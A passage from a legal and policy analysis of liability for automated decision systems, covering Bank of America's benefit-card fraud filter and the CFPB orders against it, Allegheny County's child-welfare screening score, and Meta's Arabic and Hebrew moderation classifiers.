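Claims against vendors face several difficulties. The people MiDAS flagged had no contract with these companies, and courts are reluctant to hold a company liable in negligence for purely financial losses to strangers. A constitutional claim avoids that problem, but the claimant must show that the private company was acting for the state. Responsibility was also divided between the vendors and the agency. The developer may well be responsible for a fault in importing data, but the decision to treat a failure to respond as fraud was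 the agency's to make, because it had legal authority over the findings. The best argument against a vendor is that it helped build software to issue fraud findings without human review, so it could foresee the harm a bad match would cause.

The dispute reached the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023). Two officials, Steven Geskey and Sharon Moffett-Massey, had appealed against the five named claimants. Those claimants had not appealed against Fast or CSG. Only Suzette Heathcote, who had asked to join the lawsuit, appealed against the vendors, and SAS was not a party to either appeal. An appeal like Heathcote's ordinarily settles whether a newcomer may join, and even a win for her would not have made a vendor liable. *Cahoo* therefore gives little help to future claimants seeking a precedent that vendors must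 compensate people whom a public agency has wrongly flagged.

### Bank of America's filter

The private company had a much more direct role in California, where the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) decided who was eligible for benefits and Bank of America held the money and ran the cards. The bank had put security chips in its other consumer debit cards since 2014, but until July 2021 the EDD cards had only magnetic stripes, which thieves can copy. The bank said this was because its contract with EDD did not provide for chips.

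Thefts rose sharply in the pandemic. Until 28 September 2020, when a customer reported a theft, the bank's staff could compare where the money was withdrawn with where the customer lived or usually used the card, look at footage from the bank's own cash machines, or call the customer. The bank then replaced these checks with a filter that had three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law.

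One indicator covered transactions made with the card's PIN. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025) cites evidence that, in practice, this indicator flagged every report of theft from a cash machine. Because it flagged all of these reports, honest and dishonest, its likelihood ratio within that group was 1, and a flag did not change the probability of fraud. The indicator was a rule against paying one kind of report, and no choice of threshold could have improved it.

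For most of the next six months the bank also froze the accounts of people whose reports it had rejected this way, so they could not spend their benefits or receive new ones. To get an account unfrozen, Californians generally had to prove their identity to EDD. The bank has said it thought EDD was better placed to check identities. But in July 2020 EDD had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it was resolving 1% of incoming calls. The bank had been in touch with EDD at least weekly that summer but did not tell it about the filter in advance.

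On 30 November 2020, someone in Los Angeles withdrew $1,003 from Lindsay McClure's account while she was 127 miles away in El Cajon. She told the bank this when she reported the theft. The bank rejected her claim in a letter dated one business day after her report, and later froze her account for 55 days. The filter left out a comparison of locations, which had been one of the bank's usual checks before September and would at least have given the bank reason to look further.

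The bank also applied the filter to reports it had already investigated and paid, and reversed permanent credits on more than 11,000 of them. Kuang Ting Chong got $1,000 back after a theft in July 2020, and in September the bank wrote to Chong that the credit was permanent. In October it took the money back, which overdrew the account, and then put new benefit payments toward the overdraft. It restored the $1,000 in December, after Chong sued. Until at least December 2021, the bank left such reversals in place unless the customer asked it to reconsider.

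### The duty to investigate individually

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the federal rule that implements it, Regulation E, set a timetable for a bank that receives a report of an unauthorised transfer:

| What the bank must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Investigate, decide and report the result | 10 business days |
| Do the same after provisionally crediting the customer | 45 calendar days |
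| Do the same, after a provisional credit, for purchases in shops and some other transfers | 90 calendar days |
| Correct an error it has found | 1 business day |
| Explain a conclusion that there was no error | 3 business days |

A bank has at most 45 days to investigate a disputed cash machine withdrawal, because the 90-day limit does not apply to these withdrawals. To take more than ten business days, it must first put the disputed money back in the account. The bank therefore generally bears the loss after the first two weeks of an investigation, but it can take the credit back if it finds that the customer authorised the withdrawal.

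The bank also has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised. It must investigate in good faith, review at least its own records, and have a reasonable basis if it concludes that the account was correct.

A flag from the filter met none of these requirements. It placed a report in a suspicious category, but the Act requires the bank to determine whether the customer authorised the specific transfer. The CFPB found that the bank had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports without looking at anything beyond the filter's result. The bank could have used the filter to decide which reports to examine first or most closely, but not to replace the examination.

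The CFPB also relied on consumer protection law, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Weighing injury against benefits resembles the Hand formula, but the formula does not consider whether the people harmed could have protected themselves. The bank's customers could not get through to EDD, and the bank's rejection letters did not mention that it had frozen their accounts. The CFPB went further with the 11,000 reversed credits and called the practice abusive, meaning that the bank took unreasonable advantage of people who could not protect their own interests.

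### The orders of July 2022

A private lawsuit stopped the filter in June 2021. In *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the bank from considering the filter's results when it resolved theft reports on EDD cards. The two sides had submitted the injunction's wording. The injunction also entitled customers to a written explanation (Orrick, *Bank enjoined from administering prepaid debit cards for EDD benefits*, 2021).

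A year later, on 14 July 2022, the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million the same day (OCC 2022). The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

The CFPB's order was slightly looser than the injunction. It forbade the bank to reject a report or freeze an account "solely" because of an automated fraud filter, so the bank could still count a filter's result as evidence. The bank also had to let Californians verify their identity with it directly, including at branches, and assess how its programme would handle another surge in customers.

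The bank had to repay the amounts it had wrongly refused and pay each person a lump sum for the harm of going without the account. It also had to offer an individual review, run by an independent administrator, to anyone who could document larger losses, such as a car or a home lost while their account was frozen. The CFPB put the total harm at hundreds of millions of dollars (*Bank of America, N.A*, 2022). People whom a state had found ineligible for benefits were not entitled to redress. Michigan's refunds did not include a similar lump sum.

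*BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reported that the OCC terminated its order in June 2026. The CFPB's order is due to run until July 2027, and its case page listed no early termination as of June 2026. The CFPB may still end it sooner, as it did with a similar order against U.S. Bank. According to the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association*, that bank had also frozen benefit cards during the pandemic without giving customers an adequate way to regain access, and had to pay a $15 million penalty and $5.7 million in redress. The CFPB (2025) ended that order in September 2025, less than two years after making it, noting that U.S. Bank had made the required payments and taken steps to prevent new violations. Banks must still investigate after an order ends because the underlying statute is unchanged, but the regulator loses its closest means of checking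 that they do.

### Testing the pandemic defence

Bank of America's main defence is that it faced "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history", according to a court filing quoted in American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. A bank employee's declaration cites the California state auditor's estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims as of January 2021. Theft reports had surged over the summer, and the bank had to act on each one within days.

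But the auditor's estimate covers people who obtained benefits they were not entitled to, while the filter was meant to catch cardholders who falsely reported a theft. An impostor with a benefit card might well do both, but the total for benefit fraud does not give the rate of false theft reports. The same employee's declaration was evidence that outsiders had stolen tens of millions of dollars from the cards. Widespread theft is a reason to expect more honest reports, particularly from people whose cards are easy to copy.

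The bank's staff developed the filter in late summer and approved it in late September. An internal presentation that month shows that the bank knew what the law required and judged it too much work. In it, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a "detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable".

The 188,000 reports came in over about 36 weeks, or roughly 5,200 a week. If an investigator could close ten a day, the bank would have needed about 105 investigators. If the filter also flagged three false reports for every honest one, the bank would have needed about 420. Hiring and training that many people in a pandemic would have taken time, so backlogs in the first month or two would have been understandable. But a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets could probably have done it by the spring.

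The freezes are somewhat easier to justify, because a thief or an impostor can empty an open account while the bank investigates. But milder measures were available, and on 18 March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. Customers could not use a blocked card until they verified their identity, but they could do this with the bank and did not have to reach EDD. Nothing about the fraud appears to have prevented the bank from doing the same in September 2020.

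The bank's own mistake created a natural test of the freezes. From 4 October to 2 December 2020, it failed to freeze flagged accounts as it had intended. If the freezes were preventing heavy losses, losses on flagged accounts should have been much higher in those weeks than after 17 December, when the bank froze them again. That comparison would be more useful to the defence than any statewide fraud figure.

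In the current litigation, the bank also argues that it cannot tell legitimate cardholders from criminals, so some of any further compensation would go to criminals. This makes it hard to design a payout, but it does not justify rejecting reports automatically, because the Act puts the burden of proof on the bank. If the bank cannot show that a customer authorised a withdrawal, the customer is entitled to the money.

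### The lawsuit in California

In June 2025 Judge Gonzalo Curiel, of the federal district court in San Diego, allowed the private claims against the bank to proceed as class actions for more than 100,000 Californians who had reported thefts from cash machines. In June 2026 the bank asked him to break up the classes, arguing that new evidence of benefits fraud had made a class trial impossible (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). On 18 August 2026 Curiel refused most of the bank's separate request to rule for it without a trial, and the bank must face trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud*.

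Much of the money at stake is triple damages. The Act allows them when a bank neither gives a provisional credit in time nor investigates in good faith, among other circumstances. Candace Koole lost $8,760 to thieves in December 2020 and got it back 96 days after reporting the loss. Triple damages on her loss would be $26,280. The bank argues that it repaid everyone's claims in full after the 2022 orders, so nobody has actual damages left to triple. If that were right, a bank could reject every report, wait to see whether customers sued or regulators intervened, and then pay only what it had owed from the start.

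The claimants are also seeking punitive damages. Curiel found a genuine dispute about whether the bank acted with malice or oppression when it introduced the cash machine indicator, understaffed its call centre and delayed adding chips, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026) by Altshuler Berzon, one of the claimants' law firms. The ruling leaves that dispute for trial.

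One of the surviving claims is a due process claim, like those Michigan's claimants brought. The bank's customers allege that it acted as an arm of the state when it froze their benefits. They do not have to win that argument to recover, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives them rights directly against the bank that held their money. No comparable statute set out what Fast, SAS or CSG owed the people MiDAS accused.

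## The Allegheny County child welfare score

Since August 2016, the workers who answer the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The county left every decision to a person, unlike Michigan, where MiDAS could find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at their cases. A false positive from the screening tool can send an investigator to a family's home and may begin a process that ends with a child in foster care, while a false negative can leave a child in danger.

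Human judgment makes a wrong score less dangerous, but it also makes it harder for a family to prove that the score harmed them.

### From a phone call to a score

State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect, so the score matters only for the less serious reports, which screeners can dismiss. The county received 11,751 of these in 2017, about three-quarters of all reports, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

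Once a screener has entered the details of a call, the software searches a county database for records on the people involved, including child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental health records. For each child in the household, it estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. It then converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score corresponds to 5% of the children in the developers' test data, so a 20 means a child ranks in the riskiest 5%. The screener sees a single result for the household, based on the highest-scoring child.

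Under the rules in force in 2024, if the score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can override either default. An older version of the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page said that calls with the highest scores "must be investigated", but in the tool's first two years staff investigated only 61% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation.

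The score goes no further than the hotline. The investigator who visits the family does not see it.

The county adopted the tool because its screeners had been inconsistent, dismissing about a quarter of the highest-risk reports and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The model defined those risk levels, so the comparison is somewhat circular. But among the children the county investigated, half of those with the highest scores entered foster care within two years, compared with 1% of those with the lowest.

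### Wrong scores on the screen

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were returning zeros instead of real figures, including figures about a family's child welfare history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked with the county to find out what screeners had done with the wrong scores. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the score on the screen and the decision that followed. Their data covered January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

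| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Screen showed 11–15, correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11–15, correct score was the same or lower | About 30% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" label by mistake | 57% |

Screeners were good at catching scores that were too low. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated when the screen showed a much lower score as when it showed the label. Later outcomes also supported the screeners' judgment. Among investigated families whose scores of 11–15 were too low, the county opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for other families in that range.

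Staff were much worse at catching overestimates, so their review protected families from false positives less well than it protected children from false negatives. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff clearly corrected scores that were too high only in the top range, where they still investigated 57% of the families mistakenly given a mandatory label.

The results also do not prove that screeners recognised the errors. Screeners may have judged the calls and records as they always had, and the correct score was based on many of the same records. This matters little in practice as long as screeners keep reading the records. These screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired later would do as well. In a survey in early 2017, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records further after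 seeing a high score, in some cases because they had already done so. In interviews that the county summarised in 2024, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

A more recent study suggests that wrong scores are most dangerous when they are very high or very low. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones, though they seldom changed a decision to match a score. If screeners in Allegheny County behave similarly, an error that moves a family from 9 to 12 will rarely matter, while one that moves it from 15 to 19 could.

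Human review also depends on having enough staff. In late 2017, with colleagues on leave and calls increasing, the county's screeners began sorting reports into piles before running the score, based on how serious each allegation sounded. A week or two later, some reports in the least serious pile turned out to have high scores. The county had no monitoring to detect this and said it was "lucky to catch the issue at all".

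### One score for the whole household

The technical fault was clearly a mistake, but other complaints concern the tool working as its developers intended. The main critique is *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The county had given them family records, the model's weights and three months of data from early 2021.

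Their first objection is to using the highest score in the household. In their example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, who has a low score, but the screener sees a high-risk label for the whole family.

This rule makes large families look riskier. By design, 15% of children in the test data score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of including at least one such child. Siblings share many records, so the real effect is smaller. Still, the second version of the tool put 24% of all reports in the high-risk group. The ACLU found that the rule gave a high-risk label to 33% of Black households and 20% of other households.

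The county has a reasonable argument for considering every child, because its staff had to assess the whole household even before the tool existed. But considering every child does not require hiding the individual scores. The software already calculates them, so showing all three would probably be a fairly small change.

The ACLU also objected to some of the records the model uses. A family member's use of mental health or other behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score, according to Youth Today's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, an Associated Press story. Parents cannot change their past, and old records can keep raising their scores. State rules require reports that investigators found baseless to be deleted after a year and 120 days, but the model counts them until then, so one false report can make the next look more serious.

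The audit's most useful finding for a claimant is that the county had alternatives. According to a summary by the ACLU of Florida, the developers could have built the model or presented its results in ways that might have been less discriminatory without meaningfully changing its accuracy.

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that in 2022 officials responded to other research on racial disparities by calling it "hypothetical" and saying that workers could always override the tool.

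The county came closer to an answer in its 2024 review of research, though the review did not mention the ACLU's audit. The county argued that the tool had reduced racial disparities, relying mainly on *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024). By the county's account, the study found that the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children with the highest scores fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the tool's development, so they had an interest in the result, but an evaluation by Stanford researchers also found a smaller gap.

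The county compares screeners who have the tool with screeners who do not, while the ACLU compares the tool with other ways of building it, so both could be right. The ACLU's comparison is more relevant in a dispute over defective design, because a product can be better than what came before and still have a flaw its maker could easily have avoided.

### Removal as a substitute for maltreatment

The county wants to know which children are in danger, but it has no reliable record of that, so the tool predicts removal from home instead. Removal is a proxy target, an outcome that developers can measure and use in place of the one they care about. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges the risk that such a model will predict how the child welfare system behaves rather than what happens to children. If judges and caseworkers have removed children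 from poor or disabled parents too readily, the model will learn to give those parents high scores.

The training data for the second version add to the problem because they exclude children whose reports screeners had dismissed. The developers used 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated after reports made between 2010 and 2014, with 32,224 for training the model and the rest for testing it. A high score also makes an investigation more likely, and the county can hardly remove a child without one, so the score can help produce the removal it predicts.

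The county replies that removal is "reasonably independent" of its child welfare office, because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. Those safeguards help, as does keeping the score from investigators, but judges rule only on the cases the county brings.

The developers' comparison of scores with hospital records is a better defence. They calculated an odds ratio for each kind of hospital visit after a report, comparing children in the high-risk group with other children. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups had the same odds of that kind of visit. They included cancer as a check, since a measure of maltreatment should not predict it.

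| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The scores clearly contain some information about harm. But Vaithianathan and colleagues go too far in concluding that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". Among children who are not Black, the high-risk label predicted cancer about as well as it predicted abusive injury, and the cancer result was statistically significant. The label was also less informative about injuries to Black children, whose households were more likely to receive it.

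The first version of the tool had a second proxy, which the county did abandon. The tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again after a dismissal, and screeners saw the higher of the two predictions. Repeated reports can come from a custody dispute as easily as from neglect. Black families were also especially overrepresented in reports, so the model tended to give them higher scores. When the developers checked the hospital data, this second prediction added nothing to the prediction of removal.

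### How long the problems lasted

The county used the first version from August 2016 to November 2018, when it introduced the second. The dates of later versions are less clear. The ACLU understood that a third version was in use in 2023, but the county's 2024 review applies that label to scores from as early as July 2019.

| Problem | How long it lasted | What the county did |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or duplicate identity numbers | August to November 2016 | Corrected the two early faults, though some duplicates remained |
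| False zeros in the data | Within the first year, by the county's account; the study's data run for 17 months | Fixed the queries by 2020 |
| Prediction of repeat reports | 27 months | Dropped it in the second version |
| Benefit and mental health records that no longer matched the training data | Part of the first version's life | Dropped the benefit records and most of the mental health records |
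| One result per household | From 2016 to at least April 2024 | Kept it |
| Removal as the target | From 2016 to at least April 2024 | Kept it and checked it against hospital data |

The county was unusually open about why it was slow to find calculation errors. The first design called for about 1,000 variables, many of them nearly identical, and each had its own piece of code. When staff found a mistake, they had to identify every variable it affected and correct them one at a time. The software saved too few intermediate steps for staff to trace errors easily. Some variables also drew on tables that staff would not complete until after the call. That could well have produced false zeros, though the county did not link it to the scores that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied.

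In its 2019 account, the county did not attribute any delay to cost and gave no price for repairs. It spent $1,185,424 on developing and evaluating the first version, including $500,000 for the model and $280,000 for the technology. The difficulties were real, but the county admitted that they came largely from the tool's own design. A court applying the Hand formula should be wary of counting them fully as a burden, because that would reward operators for building systems that are hard to test.

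The county's continued display of the prediction of repeat reports is harder to excuse. The software always calculated it separately from the prediction of removal, and only the prediction of removal could trigger the mandatory label. Once the county concluded that the prediction of repeat reports was misleading, it could have stopped showing it without waiting for a new model. The county did not say in its explanation when it reached that conclusion, so the avoidable delay may have been anything from a few weeks to most of the 27 months.

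Agencies had changed how they classified diagnoses in mental health records, and the developers could not match the new categories to the old. They dropped most of the affected records to keep the model working, not because of the fairness concerns the ACLU later raised, and planned to bring the information back in another form.

### Why families seldom recover damages

A family that wants compensation first has to overcome the county's immunity. Pennsylvania's Political Subdivision Tort Claims Act protects counties from negligence claims except in a few listed situations, such as car accidents and dangerous property, and a wrong risk score is not one of them.

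Parents can also bring a federal claim that officials violated their constitutional right to raise their children. Individual officials have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In *Ernst v. Child and Youth Services of Chester County* (1997), the Third Circuit gave caseworkers the stronger protection of absolute immunity, similar to prosecutors' immunity, for preparing and pursuing proceedings to place a child under court supervision.

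The county itself is a more promising defendant. Unlike a state agency such as Michigan's, a county can face a federal claim for damages, and it cannot use its officials' immunity. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), it is liable if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A rule that makes investigation the default for every score above 17 closely resembles a policy. But an investigation alone rarely violates the Constitution, and a judge has to approve any lasting removal of a child.

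Children whom the tool misses are even less likely to win a claim. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require officials to protect a child from a violent parent, even after repeated warnings. If a false zero lowers a child's score and the screener dismisses the report, the child will usually have no claim for later harm at home.

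Families also do not know their scores. Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who both have disabilities, took their baby to hospital in 2021 when she refused her bottles and became dehydrated. Child welfare officials accused them of neglect and took her away. In March 2023 she was still in foster care and had spent more than half her life away from her parents. The Hackneys suspected that the tool had singled them out because of their disabilities, but officials would not tell them whether she had a score or what it was. The county limits access to scores partly to protect families from stigma, but this also prevents parents from challenging a wrong score in court.

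Even a family that obtained its score would normally have to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without it. Staff investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory label. If they would have investigated 45% of those families without the label, which is about the rate for all reports in the study, the label would have caused only 12 of every 57 investigations, or 21%. No individual family could then show that the label was probably responsible for its investigation. For the typical family to succeed, the rate without the label would have to be below 28.5%, half the actual rate.

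For a child to be removed, an investigator who has not seen the score must still find a problem, the county must go to court, and a judge must agree. Under the first version of the score, about 9% of investigations led to a child's removal within 90 days. At each stage, someone has a chance to catch the error, and the county has another person whose judgment it can call the real cause.

### The federal inquiry and the tool in 2026

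A civil rights inquiry avoids some of these difficulties, because a regulator can examine how the tool treats disabled people as a group without proving what caused each removal. Several people filed complaints about the tool with the US Justice Department in autumn 2022, and the department was scrutinising it by January 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The Hackneys' lawyer, Robin Frank, filed one for them in October 2022. Frank's original task had been to help them regain custody of their daughter, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*.

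By March 2023 the department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups, and its lawyers planned to interview the Hackneys. Neither the department nor the county would discuss the inquiry.

The county defended its use of disability data. The tool has taken account of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for disabled people, partly because disabled children are more likely to suffer abuse. The county also said that disabled parents may need more support. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that there is no evidence that disabled parents harm their children at higher rates. These positions are compatible, and together they show why removal is a weak target for prediction. Disability may help predict removal because agencies have long distrusted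 disabled parents, and a parent who needs support does not necessarily need to be investigated.

The tool was still in use in late October 2026, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page. The page describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". In 2024 the county described it, more precisely, as the probability that a judge would order a child's removal. Unless the county has since changed what the model predicts, it is now telling parents and screeners that the tool measures harm, which the tool can only estimate indirectly.

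## Meta's hostile-speech classifiers in Arabic and Hebrew

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers to find posts and comments that break its rules on threats, hatred and support for terrorism. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, it wrongly removed more Arabic posts per user than Hebrew ones, and missed more harmful posts in Hebrew. A review commissioned by Meta reported both problems in 2022. One of the main repairs took another two years, and a much larger war began in the meantime.

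When Meta removes a post, the person who wrote it usually loses an audience, or loses their account temporarily, and either loss is hard to value in money. American law gives such people almost no remedy. European Union law entitles them to an explanation and an appeal, but not everyone affected by these classifiers can use those rights.

### Why accuracy differs between languages

A text classifier needs many labelled examples in each language. Hebrew has about 10 million speakers and Arabic about 400 million, according to The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024), so Hebrew examples are much scarcer.

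The shortage in Arabic is less obvious, because a classifier's training data can include millions of Arabic examples but few in Palestinian Arabic. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021) reported from internal documents that both Facebook's automated systems and its moderators struggled with Arabic's spoken dialects, which differ by country and region, even though Arabic was the platform's third most common language in 2021.

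Engineers train the classifier on moderators' decisions, so it also learns the moderators' mistakes. Suppose that moderators who don't know a dialect mistake 20 of every 100 harmless posts for violations. The classifier learns to flag similar posts, and training it on more of these decisions makes it repeat the mistake more reliably. If the company sends the flagged posts to the same moderators, they will tend to confirm the flags, and the classifier's measured accuracy will be misleadingly high.

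Retraining may therefore achieve very little until the company sends posts to reviewers who know the dialect or has people who know it relabel a sample.

### The 2022 review

In September 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and network of more than 300 companies. BSR conducted the study from September 2021 to April 2022 and published its findings in September 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the moderation, analysed internal enforcement data, and examined individual removals and account restrictions.

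BSR published no error rates. It said Meta's data were not good enough for detailed disclosure, and nobody knew how much of the content from Israel and Palestine broke the rules. Its comparison adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but could not adjust for how often content in each language broke the rules. The finding that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content is credible because BSR also looked at individual cases, but the size of the gap is unknown.

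Both kinds of error occurred in both languages. Meta had a hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. It also had too few reviewers in either language when cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because the training data included reviewers' mistakes. BSR had not measured this, and listed it among possible causes for Meta to investigate.

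Some of the harm came from Meta's policies and lists of blocked terms rather than its classifiers. Its policy on dangerous organisations drew on American terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim, and it made no exception for praising Hamas's work as the government of Gaza. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have enforced that rule. Meta also hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results after a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, although many people were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. TransUnion had made a similar mistake with another Treasury list.

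Wrong removals also had lasting effects, because Meta gives a user a "strike" for a violation, and strikes can reduce an account's reach. Meta removed the strike if a user appealed successfully, but users who never appealed kept theirs.

BSR found no intentional bias, but it found policies and practices that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Meta said that publishing its response was not an admission that any finding was correct. A claimant could still show that by September 2022 Meta had been told of a probable error and its likely causes.

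### Commitments and results

Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten of the review's 21 recommendations and parts of four more. It promised to study the feasibility of six and rejected one. Its later updates give these results:

| Recommendation | Commitment in 2022 | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Study | Launched November 2024 |
| Assess a dialect-specific Arabic classifier | Carry out | Complete, 2023 |
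| Get Hebrew classifiers working | Carry out | Complete, 2023 |
| Check accuracy of Arabic enforcement on dangerous organisations; track both error types in a crisis (two items) | Carry out | Counted as existing practice |
| Control additions to keyword blocklists (two items) | Carry out | Done by September 2022 |
| Plan standby staffing in both languages | Carry out in part | Complete, 2024 |
| Review rules and penalties on praise of violence and dangerous organisations (four items) | Carry out three, study one | Complete by 2024 |
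| Explain exactly how a post broke the rules | Carry out in part | No further action, 2025 |
| Tell users about limits on their accounts | Study | Complete, 2023 |
| Publish moderators' internal guidance | Study | Declined, 2023 |
| Track hate speech by the group it targets | Study | No further action, 2025 |
| Report governments' removal requests | Carry out | In progress, 2025 |
| Speed up urgent reports from trusted groups | Carry out in part | Complete, 2025 |
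| Explain how Meta reads its duties under terrorism law | Carry out in part | Complete, 2023 |
| Fund research on those duties | Rejected | No action |
| Preserve content that victims may need as evidence | Study | Complete, 2024 |

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as "fully implemented". This count is generous because Meta's definition of a completed item includes partial implementation. Meta (2023) had marked the recommendation for a dialect classifier complete after analysing the idea and deciding to add software that would recognise dialects. Such software helps route posts to the right reviewers but does not improve the hostile-speech classifier itself.

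Meta began routing Arabic content by dialect 26 months after the review came out. Meta said this required a fundamental change to its systems, which is plausible for a company of its size. But Meta (2024) also reported that it was able to route Arabic content more appropriately after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, so at least some improvement was evidently possible before the full system was ready. Meta expects the new routing to reduce errors, but its final update gave no measurements of the effect.

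The Hebrew classifier had a more serious gap. Meta announced its launch in 2022 and marked the recommendation complete in September 2023. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had acknowledged internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it did not have enough data for the system to work properly. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) quotes that report. If the report is correct, the known error remained in Instagram comments after Meta had marked the recommendation complete.

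Internal documents from spring 2024, which a former employee gave to The Guardian, showed that Meta regularly scored the accuracy of its enforcement in Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, but not in Hebrew. The documents described such scoring as "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions because of an "absence of translation". Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers. The former employee described these checks as ad hoc.

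The same documents described a known error in the banks of forbidden images and videos that Meta's software uses to remove matching posts. According to the documents, Meta had no process for taking out groups of items it had later judged harmless, which led to wrongful removals. Meta said that removing an item from the banks was "relatively easy", and if so, it had little excuse for leaving harmless items in.

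In an October 2024 letter, civil society organisations told Meta that its response to the review was insufficient (ARTICLE 19, *Israel and Palestine*, 2024).

### The lower thresholds of October 2023

After the 7 October attack, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and managers tightened the filters. Hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again, but only there, according to the opening of the Wall Street Journal's report, posted online by Newley (2023), one of its reporters. According to Ynetnews' summary of the report, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta normally required 80% confidence that a comment was hostile before its software acted on it, but lowered this threshold to 40% across the region and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

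If the scores were accurate probabilities, each extra comment caught by the second cut had a 25–40% chance of breaking the rules, so between 60% and 75% of them would have been harmless. But BSR had warned that the classifier was probably less accurate in this dialect, so that range is uncertain.

Meta said that more of the comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, and that it needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. That could justify some reduction, since scores calibrated on calmer traffic would understate the risk during a surge. But the classifier may also have missed more hostile comments there because it performed poorly on the dialect. In that case, a lower threshold would catch more of them but also hide many harmless comments written by the people whose language it classified least accurately.

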